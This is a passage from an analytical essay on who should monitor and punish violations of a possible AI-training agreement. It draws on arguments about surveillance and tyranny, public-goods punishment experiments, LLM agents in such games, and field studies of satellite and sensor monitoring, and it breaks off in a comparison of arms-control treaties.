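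The lack of a trend is a good reply to people who say that individuals are steadily becoming more destructive, but a weaker one to Bostrom, since a single discovery could make the world vulnerable without a prior trend. Hanson's broader worry, that "bad cases make bad law," applies to both sides. If we cannot reliably weigh unlikely catastrophes that more governance would prevent, we also cannot reliably weigh those it would cause. He suggested improving how governance works so that it brings more benefits and fewer harms.

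In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan describes totalitarian world government as a possible catastrophe. By his account, totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, mostly while trying to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quotes the chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He presents the number as a guess and adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over this prospect. Caplan fears that exaggerated warnings of disaster could lead people to accept a world government that later becomes totalitarian.

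Caplan thinks a totalitarian regime can last only if its new leaders still believe in it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao. In extracts he published on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that free rivals make committed successors hard to find. If the regime exposes its future leaders to the outside world, they may lose faith, but if it isolates them, the country may fall dangerously behind. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could isolate everyone.

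Surveillance could help such a regime with succession by exposing doubters before they reach the top. A chapter extract in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* considers another method, in which the party would use genetic tests to exclude people inclined to critical thinking. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could identify dissenters by processing vast amounts of data and might provide accurate lie detection.

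Caplan's argument depends on the premise that succession and foreign rivals, more than luck, kept past tyrannies short. The evidence for this premise is thin. Hitler's government fell to foreign armies before it had to replace him, which supports the claim about rivals but is not evidence about succession. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice despite having a free and much richer neighbor.

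The argument also does not apply directly to a body that limits AI training, because such a body would not need to transform human nature. The danger is that an overseer strong enough to enforce one rule on everybody could enforce others too. This danger would be much smaller if the overseer were an agency that its members could disband.

Whether a central overseer is worthwhile depends on how bad devastation is compared with lasting tyranny. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer would reduce the chance of devastation from 10% to 2% but raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 1% to 5%. Because the risk of devastation falls by eight points and the risk of tyranny rises by four, the overseer is worthwhile on these numbers only if devastation is more than half as bad as tyranny. A disaster could meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation even if the survivors recovered within decades. Someone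 who cares about distant generations might well consider a thousand years of tyranny more than twice as bad as such a disaster.

### Letting the watched watch back

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science fiction writer David Brin imagines two cities full of cameras. In the first, only the police see the pictures. In the second, all citizens can see them and can also watch the police. Brin prefers the second city because officials who know the public is watching are less free to abuse their power. Brin (2016) likened Singapore's plan for state-run sensors to the first city. Under Singapore's law, the government would not have needed a court's approval to use the sensor data for surveillance.

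States that can monitor each other equally well may still differ in their power to punish. Suppose that each of the five states can see everything the others do, and that a violation is worth 4 to whoever commits it. State A is much stronger than the rest and can make any violator lose 10, but each of the others can make A lose only 2. A can deter any of them alone. To deter A, at least three of the other four must act together, since two would only cancel out its gain. Each of the four may also prefer to let the others take the risk of punishing A.

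Mutual watching would still give the weaker states a shared signal of A's violations, but A would also see them organizing and could threaten them one at a time. Brin's argument therefore depends on the watched being able to penalize the watcher. Citizens of a democracy can often do this through courts and elections, but no comparable court can compel the strongest state.

Schneier (2018), in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, argues that privacy protects minorities from a majority that would outlaw behavior it dislikes. He thinks the American government would have enforced Prohibition far more effectively in the 1920s with today's surveillance. If everyone in a town can see who drinks, that information does little to help the drinkers against a majority that wants to ban alcohol.

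People must also judge what the cameras record, and they may disagree. The blog Amor Mundi (2005) quotes Brin's remark that "honorable people have little to fear if others know a great deal about them" and objects that he treats facts as self-evident once someone exposes them.

### Information that answers only agreed questions

Drexler (2024), in *Security without dystopia*, proposes structured transparency as a way to detect serious threats without giving anyone a general power to spy. These arrangements reveal the answer to an agreed question while keeping the underlying information hidden. A system might remove names, limit how many questions an investigator can ask and reject questions outside the agreed purpose. AI could search the hidden data for signs of a specific threat, such as preparations for bioterrorism. States could use similar methods to show that they are respecting an arms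 limit without exposing their other military secrets.

The political idea is that someone could collect information without being free to use it however they like. *Defense-favoured coordination* suggests a related use among equals, who could give sensitive information to a secure AI intermediary that helps them hold one another to account. If this worked, they could monitor one another closely without exposing the secrets that make inspection dangerous in Coe and Vaynman's model.

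Drexler's argument depends on the premise that the restrictions bind whoever runs the system. If one state can rewrite the software, the restrictions last only as long as that state wants them to. Bostrom, who also discusses structured transparency, suggests that the system should operate only with permission from several independent parties. Requiring all of them to agree would let a violator veto an investigation of itself, while requiring only one to agree would give little protection.

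A majority rule could largely avoid both problems, much as the three-of-five rule did for peers with separate sensors. If five parties each have an independent 10% chance of approving an improper search, at least three will approve it only about 0.9% of the time. This assumes that nobody can pressure several parties at once, but a dominant state probably could.

Even a monitoring system that works as designed could make abuse more likely elsewhere because, as Bostrom notes, it might inspire others to build surveillance systems without the same safeguards. If only one state can act on the system's findings, other states may influence what that state learns without having a say in how it responds.

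### Rulers who need fewer people

No ruler can read every file or arrest every opponent alone, so past rulers needed clerks, police and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order, leak a secret or join a revolt. Hanson (2021) writes in *Will tech help totalitarians?* that governments fall when a large enough share of the local potential military power coordinates against them. Totalitarian governments respond by planting spies among the population. They also have to watch the officials who run the surveillance, and then the people who watch those officials.

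Suppose one officer can monitor 100 people. A country of 100 million then needs a million officers, 10,000 supervisors to watch them and 100 people to watch the supervisors. If AI sorts recordings so well that each officer can monitor 100,000 people, the country needs only 1,000 officers and ten supervisors. A ruler could choose 1,000 officers for their personal loyalty, which would be impossible with a million.

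*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor of surveillance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that an ever smaller group could control a population without millions of willing functionaries. It adds that AI systems could keep a regime going after a dictator's death, which might solve the problem of succession that Caplan raises.

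This argument assumes that dependence on staff restrained past rulers. The governments Caplan describes found enough people to carry out mass murder, so the restraint was often weak. Dependence on staff may have mattered more for how long these governments lasted, since officials and soldiers could withdraw their support in a crisis.

A second premise is that AI can replace the people who punish as well as the people who watch. Monitoring software cannot arrest anyone by itself. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that autonomous weapons may put entire armies under one person's control, which would remove a much more important check. Bostrom considers a ruler with AI police and robot workers, who could kill citizens without fearing that this would cause a revolt or wreck the economy. He adds that such a ruler would usually have less reason to kill them, because the police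 could keep the ruler in power and the robots would make the country rich.

Such a ruler would still depend on other people, because chips and robots need factories, electricity and repairs. Engineers might also build hidden limits into the software. How much this dependence restrains the ruler depends on how many of these jobs AI can do and whether foreigners control any of the supplies.

If a central overseer has no rivals, refusal by its own staff may be the last check on it, and replacing those staff with AI would weaken that check. Among equals, other states can also act as a check. If state A automates its monitoring agency while states B, C, D and E remain about as strong as A, they can still compare A's accusations with their own evidence and refuse to join in the punishment.

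## Laboratory experiments on peer and central punishment

Economists can test some of these arguments in the laboratory, where they control how well players see each other's behavior and who may punish. They mostly use a public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed gives every player 0.4 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, known as a free rider, gets 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44.

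In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and can pay to punish them. Typically, one token spent on punishing takes three from the target. In experiments published in 2000 and 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that players mainly punished free riders and that groups reached high contributions. Without punishment, contributions usually decline from round to round. Purely selfish players would not punish in the last round, since they could gain nothing from it, and the same reasoning then rules out punishment in every earlier round.

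Fehr and Gächter's players knew exactly what everyone had contributed. Later experiments made this information less reliable.

### Peers with unreliable information

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni (2010) ran the four-player game for ten rounds with 192 participants in Bonn, most of them students. Each player saw a number for every other player's contribution. Depending on the group, the number was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time and otherwise random. Each player saw these numbers privately, so two players could see different numbers for the same person. Everyone knew the error rate.

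| Accuracy | Can players punish? | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of possible gains, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gains, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |

The possible gains are the difference between a group that contributes everything and one that contributes nothing, with no punishment in either. (The last row comes from an earlier experiment in the same laboratory.)

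Players punished more often when they might punish the wrong person, although the experimenters had expected them to punish less. They punished at 13% of opportunities with perfect information and at 25% with 50% accuracy, though each punishment was a little milder at 50% accuracy. With 50% accuracy, groups that could punish achieved only 10% of the possible gains over the ten rounds, while groups that could not punish achieved 44%.

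Mistaken punishment also discouraged cooperation. For each point of punishment received, players who had contributed less than average raised their next contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while those who had contributed the average or more lowered theirs by about 0.5. These reactions did not differ significantly with accuracy, so people apparently did not discount punishment that might have been a mistake.

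At 90% accuracy, contributions were almost as high as with perfect information, but the players kept paying for punishment and their gains did not grow. States could likewise comply well with an agreement and still have constant, costly disputes.

Ten rounds may be too few for the gains from punishment to exceed its costs. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) therefore used a 50-round game, played by 339 students in Sydney in groups of three. Each player contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and each contribution paid 10 tokens to every member. Everyone saw the same public record of contributions. In half of the conditions, the record wrongly listed a contributor as a free rider 10% of the time, but it never listed a free rider as a contributor. A group in which everyone contributed would therefore see at least one such error in 27% of rounds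 (1 − 0.9³).

With the usual three-for-one punishment, these errors reduced average earnings from 23.7 to 19.1 tokens per round. Groups with the same errors but no punishment earned 22.0. It is less certain that punishment lowered earnings, because the difference between 19.1 and 22.0 is statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regression but not in a direct comparison of the groups (p = 0.319).

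A harsher punishment took six tokens for each one spent and had no upper limit. Under the faulty record, it raised contributions to 16.0, compared with 9.6 with ordinary punishment and 4.0 with none. Earnings rose to 23.5, which is not clearly better than with no punishment. The harsher penalties made up for the faulty record's effect on compliance, but the cost of punishing used up most of the benefit.

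Better information also does little if punishment seldom follows. Sousa (2010) made punishment take effect only with some probability and found that it could not promote cooperation when that probability was low. This agrees with Iklé's argument about arms control.

### Giving one player the power to punish

If peers often punish the wrong people, a single punisher might do better. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) tested this with 240 participants in 48 groups of five over 30 rounds. Four players could contribute, and the fifth received the same return from the pot without contributing. In half of the groups, only the fifth player could punish. In the other half, the four contributors could punish one another and the fifth could not punish. All members saw the same signals about the others, which were correct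 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Punishment was equally costly and effective in both arrangements.

Fischer and colleagues' experiment is close to the ideal test of whether better monitoring favors peer or central punishment. They found no significant difference between the two arrangements in contributions, punishment or total earnings, at either 100% or 50% accuracy. However, each condition had only eight groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. With perfect information, most contributions were close to the maximum under both arrangements, which left little room for either to do better.

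At 75% accuracy, groups with peer punishment punished much more in the first 15 rounds than groups with a single punisher, and contributed more in the last 15. According to the study's text, the early punishment made peer groups significantly less efficient, but its table gives p = 0.142, above the study's 10% threshold. At 100% accuracy, the two kinds of group contributed about the same, so better information probably raised late contributions more under a single punisher, while it mostly reduced punishment among peers.

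Peers, unlike single punishers, also punished people who had contributed more than others. Fischer and colleagues suggest that peers may resent generous players who make them look selfish, or may be retaliating for earlier punishment. A punisher who cannot contribute has neither motive.

They conclude that centralization does not help by itself. In two earlier experiments they cite, groups with peer punishment contributed more than groups with a single, randomly chosen punisher. In a third, contributions were similar, but peers wasted more on punishment. Central punishment depends on one person's willingness to punish, so its results vary more from group to group. In an experiment by Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman, people cooperated more under an elected punisher than under one picked by chance, although the two punished in much the same way.

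### When people choose a center

In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) divided 330 participants into 30 populations, each with ten citizens and one authority picked at random. The game lasted 32 rounds, and every four rounds each citizen chose one of three groups to join: one where citizens punished each other, one where only the authority punished, or one without punishment. Everyone in a group, including the authority, saw the same signals about its citizens, with an accuracy of 100%, 90% or 50%.

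The researchers also calculated how much punishment it takes to deter free riding. In a group of ten, a citizen who keeps all 20 tokens gains 16.8, because contributing them would have returned only 3.2. Each punishment point takes three tokens, so with perfect information 5.6 points are enough. If signals can be wrong, contributors get punished too, and only the extra punishment that free riders can expect deters them. For a citizen who appears to have contributed nothing, the formula becomes

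p = 5.6 × 10/(11λ − 1),

where λ is the chance that a signal is correct. (The 11 is the number of contributions a citizen could choose from.) The required punishment rises to 6.3 points at 90% accuracy and 12.4 at 50%. At 50%, false signals would trigger about 34 points of punishment per round even if all ten citizens contributed everything, and the group can spend only 30. This is the same false-alarm problem as in the compliance condition, and it affects peers and authorities equally.

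At 100% and 90% accuracy, however, authorities punished about as much as the formula requires, while peers punished apparent free riders considerably more. This is surprising because peers paid for their own punishments and authorities did not. At 90%, citizens who had contributed everything received an average of 0.48 punishment points from peers and 0.27 from authorities.

Citizens mostly chose peer punishment when information was perfect and no punishment when it was 50% accurate. At 90% accuracy, the three groups were about equally popular, with the authority's group slightly ahead. The table shows what citizens contributed and earned in each group.

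| Accuracy | Contribution: peers | Contribution: authority | Contribution: no punishment | Income: peers | Income: authority | Income: no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.4 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 31.6 | 29.2 | 26.1 |
| 90% | 16.6 | 14.8 | 4.7 | 28.8 | 27.9 | 25.5 |
| 50% | 9.8 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 25.9 | 25.7 | 25.4 |

As monitoring accuracy rose from 90% to 100%, income grew by 2.8 tokens in groups with peer punishment and by 1.3 in groups under an authority. This is the strongest support in these experiments for the idea that better monitoring helps peers more than it helps a central authority. But citizens chose their own groups, so the more cooperative ones may have joined the peer groups when information was good, which would exaggerate the peers' gain. Fischer and colleagues assigned people to groups and found no comparable advantage for peers.

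Citizens' choices also depended heavily on how the authority punished. In four of the ten populations with 90% accurate information, the authority punished apparently cooperative citizens less often than peers did. By the end of the game, these authorities had attracted more citizens than either alternative. With perfect information, even authorities this careful attracted fewer citizens than peer punishment did.

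Accurate information therefore seems to remove one reason to delegate punishment to a central authority: a careful authority makes fewer mistakes than angry peers. Peers can still disagree about what counts as a violation, but this problem doesn't arise in the laboratory because a contribution is just a number.

The central authority also helped little when information was very poor. So if states' evidence about each other improved from poor to fairly good, a central authority might first become more attractive and then less. Nicklisch and colleagues speculate that social media, by making people's actions more visible, could lead to more decentralized societies, but they say it is too early to tell.

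None of these experiments isolates the effect of sharing a signal, but Nicklisch and colleagues compare incomes in their peer groups, where signals were shared, with those in the 2010 experiment, where they were private. After adjusting for a difference in starting tokens, incomes were higher with shared signals by 1.9 tokens at 100% accuracy, 0.3 at 90% and 1.7 at 50%. If sharing had mattered a lot, the gap should have grown as signals became less accurate and players' private signals disagreed more, but it was no larger at 50% than at 100%. This is only weak evidence that sharing matters little, because the two experiments differed in group size and in whether people could move.

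### Differences between players and states

Participants in these experiments typically earned about €14 to €16 in Bonn or A$29 in Sydney, and no group had more than eleven people. They risked losing part of an evening's pay, which is a much smaller loss than the defeat in war that a state might fear. Researchers in the Peruvian Amazon have studied monitoring with real forests at stake. People in Bonn also punish cooperative players relatively little. Where such punishment is more common, people might prefer central punishment even with perfect information.

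Players mostly could not tell who had punished them, because the experimenters shuffled their labels every round. A state that imposes sanctions usually does so openly and may face retaliation. The experiments therefore probably make peer punishment look easier than it would be between states, especially when the strongest state is the violator.

Participants could leave their group only in the experiment by Nicklisch and colleagues. Leaving cost nothing there, so citizens could abandon a bad authority. A state can often withdraw from an agreement, but it is still exposed to whatever its rivals build.

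The laboratory authorities were also much weaker than a central overseer would be. They earned more when others contributed, so they had a reason to enforce the rule well, and they could not take anyone's tokens for themselves. They saw the same signals as everyone else, which the experimenters produced honestly, with random errors that nobody could exploit. No player could hide a violation from the sensors, and no authority could take over the monitoring system, invent violations or conceal its own. These experiments therefore cannot show how much power the owner of the sensors would have.

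### AI agents as players

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), large language models played these games in place of people. The option to punish raised human players' final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20, but it lowered the AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens at every model size tested. The agents also did not seem to retaliate, since the punishment they received in one round had almost no correlation with the punishment they gave in the next.

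Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let seven AI agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without in each of 15 rounds. Members of the sanctioning group could reward as well as punish. Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B chose the sanctioning group more than 99% of the time and contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier version of the game. Agents running on o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose it only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens on average.

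The Llama agents punished only about six times for every hundred rewards, while the human players punished more often than they rewarded. It is therefore hard to attribute the agents' cooperation to the threat of punishment. The study's models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

In both experiments, the agents sanctioned one another as peers. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a version with managers, elections and adjustable transparency about punishment, which researchers could use to study how AI agents compete for power within a group. Researchers have not tested how any of this applies to states, although states could one day use similar models to run their monitoring.

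## Field studies of satellites, sensors and cameras

The laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes monitoring political. Researchers have also studied satellites, pollution sensors and cameras used by villagers, federal police, central governments and foreign embassies. These studies are messier than the experiments, but the stakes are real, and in several of them the punisher also controlled the sensors.

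### Forest alerts for villagers

Many Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon hold their forests collectively, far from any police. Outsiders do most of the clearing, often after a community member makes a deal with them without the others knowing. A community therefore has to watch its own members as well as outsiders, over a territory that averages about 6,500 hectares.

Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested whether satellite alerts could help communities monitor deforestation. They held a public lottery to choose 39 of 76 communities for a monitoring program. Thirty-six of the 39 took part, and each selected three members as monitors. The monitors received training, monthly satellite alerts of tree loss and a payment for patrolling once a month. They reported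 what they found to the community, which decided whether to confront the offenders itself or call the state authorities. Because the choice was random, the other 37 communities show roughly what would have happened without the program.

In the first year, the communities chosen for the program each lost an estimated 8.4 fewer hectares of forest, a reduction of about half. The 95% confidence interval runs from 19.4 hectares less to 2.6 hectares more, so the program may have had no effect. In the second year, the estimated reduction fell to 3.3 hectares, with an interval from 13.6 less to 7.0 more. Rainforest Foundation (2021), which ran the program, announced reductions of 52% and 21%, figures that suggest much more certainty than these intervals support. The reductions came from the half of the communities that had lost the most forest before the trial. Those communities each lost an estimated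 22 fewer hectares in the first year, though the interval for that estimate also includes zero.

The monitors may have done just as well in the second year, despite the weaker result. The Peruvian state ran a campaign against coca growing that year, and Slough and colleagues find some evidence that it reduced clearing in the most threatened communities without monitors. If so, the state was doing part of the monitors' job in the comparison group, and the second-year result understates the program's effect.

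The monitors became better at finding clearings. The number of reports they filed each month doubled over the first year, although they did not patrol more often or cover more ground, and nobody paid them per report.

People in the monitored communities offered less money for community patrols and relied less on patrols and assemblies for information about the forest, although Slough and colleagues had expected the program to encourage collective action. Residents were also 22.5 percentage points more likely to name the monitors as the authority responsible for the forest. They had left the monitoring to three paid neighbors, much as the members in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model leave punishment to a specialist. Unlike a central overseer, though, the monitors came from the community, which still decided how to respond to their findings.

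The trial combined alerts, training and pay, so it cannot show how much the satellites contributed. The villagers also depended on a Peruvian government platform for their alerts, which relied on images from the American Landsat satellites. If the government had stopped sharing the alerts, the monitors would have had to search thousands of hectares on foot.

### The same idea in six countries

The Peruvian trial was one of six with a similar design. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, combined their results, which cover 400 communities with monitoring and 347 without in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The communities monitored forests, groundwater or urban waterways. On average, monitoring reduced overuse and pollution by a modest amount, and this pooled effect is statistically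 clear, unlike the effect in Peru alone.

Purohit's brief on the six trials reports that at least 80% of communities monitored in every quarter in all the countries except Brazil. The Brazilian trial gave villages sensors to measure their groundwater, but the sensors did not work everywhere and the partner organizations had little local presence. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports low uptake across the trial's 80 communities despite careful preparation. Most of the trials lasted 12 to 15 months and outside organizations paid for them, so they cannot show whether communities would keep monitoring on their own.

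The Chinese trial came closest to giving the same information to different groups. Buntaine, Zhang and Hunnicutt (2021) separately varied whether reports on polluted waterways went to residents and whether they went to the government. Their main finding is the paper's title, *Citizen monitoring of waterways decreases pollution in China by supporting government action and oversight*. Ordinary people collected the information, but it reduced pollution through officials who could act on it. This result favors the center, although residents of a Chinese city have few ways to penalize a polluter themselves. Informing residents might do more in a place with independent courts or local elections.

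### Forest alerts for a federal agency

Brazil's space research institute started a satellite monitoring system called DETER in 2004. It compares images of the Amazon taken at different times and issues an alert where forest has disappeared. Ibama, the federal environmental police, uses the alerts to decide where to send officers. Officers who arrive while people are still clearing the land can seize or destroy their tractors. If they arrive later, they can often only issue a fine, and many offenders never pay.

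It is hard to measure how well this works because Ibama sends its officers where clearing is worst. A simple comparison therefore finds practically no relationship between enforcement and later deforestation. To solve this problem, Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover. DETER cannot detect clearing through clouds, so a municipality receives fewer alerts and fewer officers in a cloudy year, whatever its landowners are doing. They estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in cloud cover reduces fines by 5.6%. If more forest disappears the next year, the reduced enforcement is a likely cause.

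Clouds come with rain, which could affect forest clearing directly, so the study adjusts for rainfall and temperature. It also finds that clouds did not predict more deforestation before DETER existed.

Across 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, a 50% increase in enforcement reduced deforestation by an estimated 25% the following year. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 48%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. An earlier version of the study, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (2019), finds that enforcement in one municipality also reduced clearing in neighboring ones, so offenders apparently did not just move there.

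Assunção and colleagues also simulate how much forest Brazil would have lost from 2007 to 2016 under weaker enforcement. The actual loss was 69,500 square kilometers. They estimate 338,000 with no enforcement, and 279,000 if Ibama had kept issuing as few fines as it did before DETER. The second estimate probably overstates DETER's effect, because it reflects the whole increase in enforcement. According to *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon*, Ibama also received more money, staff and training at the time, along with support from the highest level of government.

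Offenders may also have adapted. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* reports that from 2008 Brazil used a second satellite system, PRODES, to enforce its environmental laws. Assunção and colleagues measure deforestation with PRODES, which does not count partial damage or the clearing of regrown forest. If landowners learned to clear land in ways that PRODES misses, the estimated benefit of enforcement is too high.

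This kind of enforcement also depends on one government being willing to continue it. According to the earlier version, the proposed federal budget for 2020 cut support for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon reached a 12-year high that year under President Jair Bolsonaro, although the satellites were still producing alerts.

| Study | Who responds | How researchers identify the effect | Estimated effect | Persistence |
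|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Communities with paid monitors | Lottery among 76 communities | 8.4 hectares saved per community in year one, 3.3 in year two, both uncertain | Two years, weaker in the second |
| Six countries | Communities, in some cases with officials | Random assignment in 747 communities | Modest reduction in overuse and pollution | Unknown beyond the trials |
| Brazil (DETER) | Federal police | Clouds that block the satellite | 25% less deforestation for 50% more enforcement | Effects from 2006 to 2016, with a political retreat later |

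We can't tell from these results whether villagers or federal officers make better use of satellites. The Peruvian estimate measures a whole new program, while the Brazilian one measures additional work by an existing police force. The two groups also face different limits. Program staff never reached two of the 39 Peruvian communities because illegal activity nearby made the trip too dangerous, and several others asked the state for help against the offenders they found. Ibama had the power to act in such places, but it could also be ordered not to.

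### Officials who report on themselves

A central government has to watch its own officials too. Local officials in China had a reason to understate air pollution because their superiors judged them partly on it. In the 2010s, the central government switched cities to automatic stations that sent readings directly to national authorities.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution that each city reported just before and just after it switched. Actual pollution would not be expected to jump on the day of the switch, so a sudden jump in the reported figures must come from how the city measured or reported it. Reported levels of PM10, a common type of particle pollution, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the old figures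 had misled them about their health risks.

In this case better monitoring helped the central government control local officials, and it also helped the public, who could see the readings. An AI company that gives a regulator its own training records is in much the same position as those officials, and a sensor that bypasses the company could remove the same temptation to misreport. But the stations only prevented false reports by local officials. A central government that wanted to hide the pollution could still change the data after receiving it, and local officials would have less evidence of their own to contradict it.

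The United States measured air pollution in countries where it had no authority. Its embassy in Beijing began posting pollution readings on Twitter in 2008, and embassies in other cities later did the same. Jha and La Nauze (2022), in *US Embassy air-quality tweets led to global health benefits*, compared how pollution changed in cities where an embassy started publishing with how it changed elsewhere. Satellite-based estimates let them include pollution levels from before the embassies had monitors. Concentrations of fine particles fell by 2 to 4 micrograms per cubic meter in the cities where embassies published readings.

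The embassies could not punish anybody. They gave residents and officials the same air-quality readings, and this was apparently enough to produce some improvement. The result is encouraging for monitoring between states because the host government did not have to supply the data. But most governments want clean air anyway, at least if it is cheap enough. A state secretly training a powerful AI system has more to lose by stopping than a government has by reducing pollution.

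The United States also owned the monitors, and in March 2025 the State Department stopped publishing the embassies' readings, citing its budget. This would matter little in a city with reliable monitors of its own, but other cities may have lost their best public record of air quality.

### Cameras that watch citizens

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition systems, using government purchasing contracts and data on local unrest. Governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

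The second finding is harder to establish, because places that buy cameras might have become calmer anyway. Beraja and colleagues therefore use the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather in the streets and which local governments cannot control. When the weather favored protest, unrest rose less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This is fairly good evidence that the purchases mattered, but a government that buys cameras after a protest may also hire informers or make more arrests, and these effects are difficult to separate completely.

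The companies that won the contracts later developed more software for both governments and commercial customers. Demand for political control therefore strengthened the surveillance industry, which could make the next generation of cameras better and cheaper.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four researchers, finds that China is more likely than other countries to export surveillance AI, and that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy it from China in years of domestic unrest. It does not find the same bias toward such buyers in American AI exports. These are correlations, and a government that fears a revolt may buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time without the cameras causing the courts to weaken. The pattern shows that rulers elsewhere can buy the tools without inventing them, but not that China can control its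 customers through the equipment.

Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied what local governments do with better information by comparing Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. Counties with surveillance spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. These differences are probably due to the surveillance if the counties would otherwise have followed similar trends.

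Xu argues that a ruler who can't identify opponents has to keep everybody reasonably satisfied. Once surveillance identifies them, the ruler can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Such arrests could also prevent the joint resistance on which Weingast's model relies. If Xu is right, citizens can lose from surveillance even if they never protest, because the government no longer needs to buy their support.

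These studies of surveillance in China are the strongest field evidence here that monitoring can strengthen a ruler. In all of them, the ruler already controlled the police and courts, and citizens could not use the cameras to watch the police, so the studies provide little evidence about monitoring among equals. But they suggest that whoever starts with more power to punish will gain more from a new sensor, unless the weaker parties can use it too.

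### From forests to rival states

Most of these results come from places where somebody could eventually call the police. Peruvian villagers could ask the state for help, and Ibama's officers could drive to a clearing and destroy a tractor. But if state A's satellite finds a forbidden data center in state E, A cannot send officers to destroy the chips without risking a war. Any effect of monitoring that depends on officers arriving quickly may then disappear entirely.

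Illegal land clearing also usually leaves longer-lasting evidence than a forbidden AI training run. The offender wants to farm or claim the land, so the cleared field usually remains and clouds only delay its discovery. A state can stop a training run, delete the records and use the same chips for something legal the next day. States already use satellites to check compliance with some arms treaties, but a missile silo is much easier to recognize than the purpose of a computation.

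Forest monitoring also exposes little that a rival could exploit. A map of tree loss would not help anyone attack a village, so the reasons Coe and Vaynman give for resisting monitoring did not apply to the communities in Peru. They do apply to states when inspectors ask to see their most advanced computing facilities.

States also have fewer chances to learn from repeated enforcement. Ibama can miss a hundred clearings and still deter the next landowner, because thousands of people are deciding whether to clear land and each can see what happened to the others. An agreement between five states might face only one or two serious violations in a decade. Even 76 communities and two years of data were too few to measure the effect in Peru precisely, so evidence from a handful of states will probably never settle the question statistically.

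## Who held the sensors and the data in arms control treaties

States monitored each other's weapons under treaties long before AI could analyze satellite images. The agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not building them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for chemical weapons. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw Iraq's disarmament after the 1991 Gulf War. The table compares these with a network that detects nuclear tests and a satellite agency that France proposed but was never created.

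| Arrangement | Who runs the sensors | Who sees the data | Who judges | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT (1972) | Each superpower | The superpower that collected them | Each superpower, after talks in a joint commission | Each superpower, by dropping its own restraint |
| Satellite agency (proposed 1978) | The superpowers at first, later the agency | The agency, with wider access unsettled | The agency interprets images, and arbitrators settle disputes | The Security Council |
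| Test-ban network (1996) | Host countries, to a common standard | All members | Each member | Members and the Security Council |
| Nuclear safeguards (1970) | IAEA inspectors | Mainly the IAEA | A board of 35 states | The Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | OPCW inspectors | The OPCW, which reports to members | A council of 41 states and the full membership | Members can suspend rights, and the Security Council can do more |
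| UNSCOM (1991–1999) | UN inspectors, with staff and equipment on loan from governments | UNSCOM and, reportedly, American intelligence | UNSCOM and the Security Council | The Security Council, and in practice the United States and Britain |

### Two rivals with their own satellites

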